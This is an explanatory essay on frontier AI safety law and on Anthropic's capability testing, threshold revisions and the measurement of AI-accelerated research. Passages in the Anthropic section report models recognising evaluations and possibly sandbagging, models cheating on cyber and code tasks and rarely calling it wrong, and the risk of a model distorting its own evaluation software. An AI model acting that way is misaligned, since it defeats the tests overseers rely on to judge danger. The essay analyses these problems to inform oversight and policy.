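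American states use a higher compute threshold and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later rounds of training, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

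A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but it measures only what a company sells. Inflation and growth will bring more companies over the threshold without making their models riskier, and a laboratory with billions from investors but no product would stay below it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an early version of the federal FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, tried to close that gap by also considering how much a developer spends on AI. But another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the same bill let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This would have let them remove harmless models from the law but not add efficient, dangerous ones.

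California's process for updating its definitions is slower. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### California and New York

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State lawmakers then moved from making developers liable for harm towards making them publish their safety policies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe, how those assessments affect its release decisions, and how it manages risks from internal use. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments and their results.

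SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. The developer's framework has to describe how it uses third parties, and its release report has to say how far they were involved. A developer could legally report that they weren't involved at all, though this would be embarrassing. Illinois legislation goes further by providing for annual third-party audits, according to Huxiu.

The law does define what developers should be looking for. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

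- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Advances in AI don't make the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries out of date, although inflation slowly lowers the real value of the $1 billion damage threshold. The words "single incident" matter more. If a model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might count 10,000 separate incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from 2026 left out "single incident". The definition also doesn't specify which result on a simulated network corresponds to $1 billion in damage, so developers have to work that out themselves.

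New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The remaining differences are mostly in reporting and supervision.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
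|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Congress could still override both laws. A draft called the Great American AI Act might have done so, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the three proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

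Neither state has to approve a model or judge whether its tests were good. The main legal risk for a developer is breaking its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a commitment to a demanding test. The fines are also small compared with Europe's. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and the equivalent of $300 million in Europe.

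### When it makes sense to require a process

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, and David Lazer, a political scientist, named this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguish three ways a regulator can control a risk. It can tell firms which equipment or methods to use, set a result they must achieve, or make each firm study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Food-safety rules often take the third approach, requiring a factory to find the points where contamination could enter, decide how to control each one and keep records.

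Coglianese and Lazer argue that each approach suits different conditions. Prescribing a method works when firms are similar and the regulator knows which method is effective. Requiring a result works when the regulator can measure it. Requiring a plan makes most sense when firms vary too much for one method and the outcome is hard to measure, because firms know their own operations better than any regulator does.

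One reason to require a testing process from frontier AI laboratories, rather than specific tests, is that the outcome is hard to measure, since the law is meant to prevent catastrophes that may never happen. The stronger reason is change over time. There are only about five leading American laboratories, and they build broadly similar models, so a regulator could probably write one good test plan for all five today, but it would be out of date within a year.

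The approach fails when a firm's interests differ from the public's and the regulator can't tell a serious plan from one that exists only on paper. Both are dangers here. A developer would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, but it loses money immediately when it delays a release. Paperwork is also easy to produce. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a free template with sections on rigorous evaluation and on when a model might reach a higher level of risk. The template can save a careful company time, but a careless company can also copy it to produce a plan that looks serious.

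There is some evidence that planning requirements work. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examined rules in 14 American states that made factories plan how to cut their toxic chemicals. Those factories reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere did. Bennear could check this because factories also had to report the quantities they released. But nobody can count the catastrophes that an AI safety framework prevented, so a regulator needs experts who can judge the quality of the tests instead.

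### Three proposals in Congress

The federal proposals of late 2026 are meant to supply that missing check. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mostly in who would do the testing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
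|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or verifies | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have evaluators test models before developers used them internally and again before public release. Its scope would include much of what the European law leaves uncertain. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it is "built to adapt as the technology changes." Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so officials would be unwise to choose the first tests when the bill passed, because many could be useless by the time the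 duty began.

Supporters of independent verifiers think verifiers can keep up better than officials can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases about an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that nobody can write perfect rules and freeze them, and that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the least demanding verifier if developers choose and pay their own. Under the July version, the government would have licensed and overseen the verifiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The revised bill has no binding safety standards, so its verifiers would face much the same difficulty as the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire by the end of December.

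Government testers would need far more people than they have. Discussing an earlier proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a testing requirement can be enforced only as far as the US testing centre has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government tests might be faster and more independent than tests by a new private industry. That seems right if Congress pays for the staff, since the centre's present $10 million a year would not be enough.

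### Vague duties and weak enforcement

Vague wording and weak enforcement are separate problems, although each makes the other worse. A vague duty can work if a capable regulator keeps telling developers what it means, while even a precise duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. They mainly objected to companies writing their own rules. A government can write the rules without putting benchmarks into a statute by issuing standards that officials are free to revise, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

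Among the laws now in force, the EU's comes closest to this on paper. The testing it requires can change as tests improve, the regulator can demand access to a model, and the Commission can order a recall. Much of the law's effect depends on whether the AI Office ever rejects an evaluation as inadequate. Until it does, developers have to guess what "state of the art" requires, and assuming that last year's tests are enough takes the least work.

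The AI Office could raise the standard without writing a list of benchmarks. It could ask each developer which result on its tests would have led it to delay or restrict the model, and whether a model of that strength could realistically have produced such a result. A developer with a worn-out test would struggle to answer the second question. A small staff can read and challenge those answers much faster than it can build a new simulated network, but it would still need to run some tests itself to check the answers.

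## Anthropic's danger tests and the risk of hollow compliance

Anthropic required itself to test its models almost two years before the EU's testing requirement took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, commits the company to testing its models for a few catastrophic dangers and strengthening its safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. Most of the tests used to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold were rule-out tests, in which failure indicates that the model is still below it. By February 2026 Anthropic's best model could pass most of these tests, but the company still had to decide whether each new model had reached the next threshold.

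### What a pass and a fail can prove

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains that making a weapon takes many abilities, so testers pick one that any dangerous model would need. A model that fails the test lacks something essential, but one that passes may still lack the other abilities. Anthropic therefore takes a pass to mean that the test is no longer useful, not that the model is dangerous.

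An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 98% of the time, and a harmless one 70% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.7%

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 13%

A model that fails the test is about 14 times less likely to be dangerous, while a pass hardly changes the estimate. Once every harmless model also passes, a pass leaves the estimate at about 10%, where it started.

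This works only if a model that fails a test really lacks the ability, so Anthropic tests several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and often counts the highest score. Staff then write a report, an internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision.

### Biology

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It released the model with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

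The next biological threshold was the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. By February 2026 Anthropic's automated tests for this were "largely saturated". Opus 4.6 was the company's first model to pass all six tasks in a set on computational biology. It also scored 60% on questions about unusual biological engineering, while biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them. Nobody knew which score on those questions should cause alarm, and Anthropic warned that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small rises.

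The company relied instead on experts who probed the model and on trials with people. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan a new biological procedure, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In the other, specialists wrote a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, compared with 5.6 for a group that had used the older Opus 4.5.

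Opus 4.6 appeared to help less than the older Opus 4.5, but the group using it had three days instead of four, so the difference may reflect the shorter deadline. Such trials are also small and hard to repeat under the same conditions.

Anthropic ruled that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it found the ruling less clear than it would have liked. By June it was using two new thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. It placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

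The latest trials, of Mythos 5.2, appeared in November. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump before it happened.

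### Hacking

The policy in force in early February 2026 had no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic tested for it anyway. Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the Cybench challenges that the company used on the first attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts, it solved them all. Anthropic concluded that all its cyber tests were saturated and could no longer track progress.

That was a slight exaggeration, since Opus 4.6 scored only 66% on another benchmark, CyberGym, and failed 4 of the 49 challenges in Anthropic's wider set. But the company was right that it needed harder tests, and it had some within months. In June, Mythos 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of writing working attacks, though only modestly better than Mythos Preview. By September Anthropic was reporting results from four demanding tests, including ExploitBench, on which it said Mythos 5.1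 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra had completed the original ExploitBench by then, so at least one of the replacements was already becoming too easy.

### Automated research

In February the threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. The system card lists these results, among others:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
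|---|---|---|
| Making low-level code run faster | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental software |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Self-contained research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |
| Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 |

The last result is odd because Opus 4.6 narrowly failed the SWE-bench tasks, which belonged to a lower threshold than the others, while passing harder tests. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this. Later that month, OpenAI reported serious faults in many of the Verified problems that its own model had struggled with.

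The model had passed most of the automated tests, so the ruling depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on the surrounding software would probably make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said no, three said yes, and two thought it already could. Some of the five who answered positively had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the company reported the result as 0 out of 16.

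Even with a clean zero from 16 randomly chosen people, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. This wasn't a clean zero, and Anthropic had changed its sample from earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change, since heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

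Anthropic called this ruling more tenuous than the one for any previous model. It therefore published a "Sabotage Risk Report", an argument about the danger of the model acting against the company's intentions. The policy required such an argument only for models above the threshold.

### When models recognise or cheat the test

Harder tests help less if models behave differently when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test of ability could deliberately do badly, so that a rule-out test wrongly suggests it lacks a dangerous ability. In a test of conduct, it might behave better than usual, as some cars cleaned their exhaust properly only during emissions tests.

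To check whether Opus 4.6 was holding back on tests, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that accompany recognition of a test. The model's scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, which is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. In a staged test of misconduct, however, the model very often recognised that it was being tested, including in runs where it didn't say so.

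Newer models recognise more often that they are being tested. In 43% of Anthropic's behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked this recognition to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post in which cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how recognition changed the model's behaviour. An audit would count towards the 43% whether the model became more careful or more reckless. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

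Cheating usually distorts scores in the opposite direction. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of five models on cyber tasks, with 475 runs for each. It defined cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
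|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

When the institute later asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The rates for the three OpenAI models are too close to rank, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be due to chance.

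In a rule-out test, undetected cheating is the safer kind of error, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. But it also makes the test look too easy, so testers may discard it while it still works. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a code-optimisation test, though the company didn't think such problems changed its overall assessment.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the testing software and analyse results. A model with harmful aims could use that work to distort its own evaluation. The company found no evidence of such aims and did not consider the risk significant for this model, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

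### How Anthropic rewrote the policy

Changing tests have caused problems for the policy from the start. The first version specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work by itself. When Anthropic replaced those tasks in 2024, it acknowledged that the policy could also be read as requiring a formal amendment for the change. The second version removed the ambiguity. Anthropic (2026) records this in its public history of the policy.

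The third version, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports covering all released models, and procedures for outside review. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, that model was the first Anthropic assessed under the new rules, which put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk.

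Worn-out tests were part of the reason. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that ruling out the threshold for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reported that the company also admitted its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

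The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The same post accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It said the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

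Honesty is a real gain, but a company that can rewrite its duty when the tests fail is unlikely to break it. Anthropic had made four more revisions by July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. At least one strengthened outside control. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

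### Compliance without the purpose

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this common definition is too narrow, because an organisation can also carry out its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. A hospital might train every nurse in hygiene, keep perfect records and see no fall in infections.

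Hollow compliance is this second kind of gap applied to testing. A developer meets its duty to test, but the tests no longer measure what the duty was meant to check. This is harder to notice than a broken promise to test, because the tests still take place and the reports appear on time.

Hollow compliance can arise without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so intentionally, while in others the gap emerged without anyone planning it. A safety team that repeats last year's tests because a launch is two weeks away could easily belong to the second group.

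Gaps between means and ends are most likely when outsiders can't see what an organisation does or measure what it achieves, and both are problems in preventing AI catastrophes. Stricter rules can widen these gaps, because a fixed list of tests is easy to enforce but keeps developers running outdated ones. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate social responsibility should examine the effects of companies' activities as well as whether companies carry them out.

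An outsider can look for signs of hollow compliance in the documents developers publish. Perhaps the most useful sign is that the developer never states what result would have changed its decision. In the November biology trials, the estimated saving in working time nearly doubled from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

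Another warning sign is a threshold that moves as models approach it. In earlier rounds of the virus trial, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important signal. For Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, it required an average below 1.8. The change didn't affect the ruling, because the group averaged 6.6, but a later model whose users averaged three errors would cross the old threshold and not the new one.

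The definition of the biological threshold changed too, with more serious consequences. In February, a model that substantially accelerated a state's existing weapons work could have crossed it. On 26 May, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the higher threshold to cover new weapons, in order to "better track the threat model of concern". It placed Mythos 5 below this threshold while stating that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might well have counted as a crossing under the February definition. The new definition may be better, but given the timing, outsiders should ask how the model would have fared under the old one.

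Outsiders can also check whether a developer replaces its tests or only stops using them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, about four months before the ruling on that model. Old wording can also remain in system cards. The Opus 4.6 card describes a set of research tests as "load-bearing" in one passage but explains in another that automated tests did not count towards the ruling.

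Two subtler signs concern how a developer reaches its conclusions. One is checking only the inconvenient answers, and Anthropic described no follow-up with the eleven staff who had said no. The other is relying on a chain of comparisons between models. In October Anthropic ruled that Claude Haiku 5.5 was below CB-2 because it was less capable than three other models that were also below it. Anthropic (2026) explains that it used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5 in this area. That is reasonable for a small model, but any mistake about the larger models would carry over to Haiku 5.5.

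Anthropic shows all of these signs to some degree, but it seems to have been improvising rather than faking compliance. Nearly all the evidence comes from its own publications, and a company that wanted to pass off uninformative tests as proof of safety would be unlikely to report that they had stopped being informative. Anthropic also paid for trials with people when it could have kept publishing question-set scores.

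### Whether precaution and judgement are enough

Anthropic has a good reply to the charge of hollow compliance. It can stop trying to prove that a model is harmless and act as if the danger were real. A false alarm would inconvenience some customers, but wrongly treating a dangerous model as harmless could kill many people.

Anthropic has several times been more cautious than its test results strictly required. It gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards in 2025 because of doubt alone. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy two months earlier had contained no threshold for hacking. In September it gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than it used for some other models rated CB-1, restricting research that people could use for harm as well as good.

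Anthropic was less cautious when caution would have required more of it. In February, uncertainty about automated research obliged it to do little more than write a report, because it already had the required level of security. Assuming that Opus 4.6 had crossed the higher biological threshold would have required a new level of safeguards. Anthropic admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about that threshold but ruled that the model had not crossed it. The trials gave it some grounds for that decision, so the contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic ruled as it did to avoid the new safeguards.

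Safeguards also come under commercial pressure once a model is on sale. Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public as Fable 5 less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the new filters as cautious and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August Anthropic loosened the filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the blocked requests were mostly harmless, the change made the precaution less of a burden and so more likely to last. An outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests got through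 before and after the change to tell whether it also weakened the protection.

Precaution therefore still requires good tests, because somebody has to test the safeguards. Anthropic relies on filters to make Fable 5.2 available to everyone. But it had already needed to write harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 because the older ones were close to saturation, and testing before launch had missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

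Expert judgement may be the best evidence available when tests are no longer informative, but the people who make the final ruling also run a company that profits from the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model with its existing level of safeguards, but he considered the system for deciding this broken and other companies' systems worse. In November he accepted the biology ruling on Mythos 5.2 but disputed the ruling on whether AI was speeding up research, for which Anthropic has a separate threshold.

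Filters on customers' requests can't address that last danger, because the research takes place inside Anthropic. The main substitute for a test there is the risk report. Outsiders can at least examine its claims, as METR did when it found the evidence in the February report inadequate.

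## Thresholds based on real-world effects

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is outcome-based, meaning that it describes an effect in the world rather than a test or score. The company crosses it when AI progress speeds up enough and AI itself is a large part of the reason. California's definition of catastrophic risk is also outcome-based, because it specifies a number of deaths and injuries.

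A threshold such as a doubling in the speed of research will still be meaningful after models reach the top score on today's benchmarks and those benchmarks are forgotten. However, someone has to measure the speed and work out what caused the increase.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026 and gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

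- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares that rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
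- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means that one year brings the progress that would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples the computing power used in training and also triples what developers get out of each unit of it, so "effective" computing power grows ninefold. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate would make the gain in one year 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

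Anthropic needed several attempts to arrive at this definition.

| Version | What would have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | One year's growth in effective computing power, observed or projected, equal to two average years between early 2018 and early 2024 (roughly 1,000-fold) |
| February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same idea, but explicitly about overall progress in AI abilities |
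| July 2026 | The current wording, which excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing |

Anthropic changed the wording in April because readers had noticed that the February version could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to its history of the policy. Researchers who do twice as much work don't necessarily make twice as much progress.

The July change addressed the possibility that AI might only offset a slowdown from other causes. If hiring and chip purchases slowed enough to halve the rate of progress, and AI made up the whole loss, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, yet progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count because it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

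None of these revisions replaced a worn-out benchmark, but they could still have changed whether a threshold was judged to be met. If the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's example were real, a year of 81-fold growth would meet the present definition but fall far short of the 1,000-fold growth in the 2025 version. An outcome-based threshold always has a baseline, and whoever writes the policy can change that baseline. In this example the revision made the threshold easier to cross, so it is hard to accuse Anthropic of moving it out of its models' reach.

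### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's November study was the first detailed outside attempt to find out whether the rate of progress had doubled. Its main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared Anthropic's models' rate of improvement on this index since October 2025 with their rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

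Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic made almost 23 months of progress at the earlier rate in a single year. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

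METR also looked at training compute, staff numbers, AI use and employee surveys. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

That qualification about tasks is easy to overlook. Scripps News (2026) reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

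Data from unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these data also rule out the explanation that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With public models alone, one could still argue for that explanation. An outsider who could test only released models would have seen a weaker signal, and seen it later.

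Anthropic's definition of the threshold doesn't include a benchmark, but the main published evidence about it is an index made of benchmarks. If those benchmarks saturate, the index will understate progress, and somebody will have to add harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned in the same month that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The definition can still be used despite this difficulty, but only as long as people keep producing new tests.

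Even a year of data could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, because METR's confidence interval runs from well below 2 to well above it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, again writing in a personal capacity and without having seen the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that it had not been crossed as of the mid-July models. The two views are compatible, because Cotra was judging progress up to October.

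### What sped it up

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, though it called this guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute produces the final model, but researchers also need computing power to try out ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to buy more of this experimental compute to match. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the rate of progress depends on both:

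progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. For progress to double, L has to rise about 3.5-fold if C is unchanged, twofold if C also doubles, and only 13% if C quadruples. An observed doubling could therefore mean that AI had transformed research at Anthropic or barely helped, depending on how much hardware the company bought. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute is counted.

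This may matter less for the threshold than it seems, because Anthropic requires only that a "substantial" contribution from AI be plausible, and a share of 40% might well qualify. It matters more for governments, because if experimental compute drives much of the acceleration, limiting that compute would slow it.

Cotra took the doubling as given and asked how much AI must be helping each researcher. Better methods are only one input into a model's abilities, alongside training compute, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

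The match is striking, but self-reports are weak evidence. A METR trial in early 2025 found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR cited its earlier research on such surveys when it criticised the one in Anthropic's February report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised more basic questions about another survey, including what Anthropic had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering. AI tools have improved greatly since METR's trial, so little can be inferred from its result about their effect now. The trial is still a good reason not to treat people's estimates of their own speedup as measurements.

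The same trial shows why a threshold might be based on real-world effects. METR gave some of its software tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), so a trigger based on test scores would have counted code that reviewers rejected.

Outsiders can't resolve the dispute over causes because Anthropic redacted the most directly relevant material. According to Cotra, this includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Mowshowitz notes that it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could report that it had found none likely to stop further acceleration. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even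 though people who had seen the evidence disagreed about the causes.

### A threshold met in advance

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering and shows that the company's position changed within about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

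One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the later statement is about where the company's research is heading.

Zinner defends the use of expectations because the research behind a model is finished by the time its benchmark scores show faster progress, so a company that waited for the scores would always decide late. But a forecast is much harder to check than a trend. The prospectus did not identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or a date. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

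It is also unclear how much the decision changed. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, closer logging of all its important AI development, and systematic checks on how its models behave. None of them requires a pause. The policy does commit the company to delaying development, but only if it can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained and concludes that it has a clear lead over competitors.

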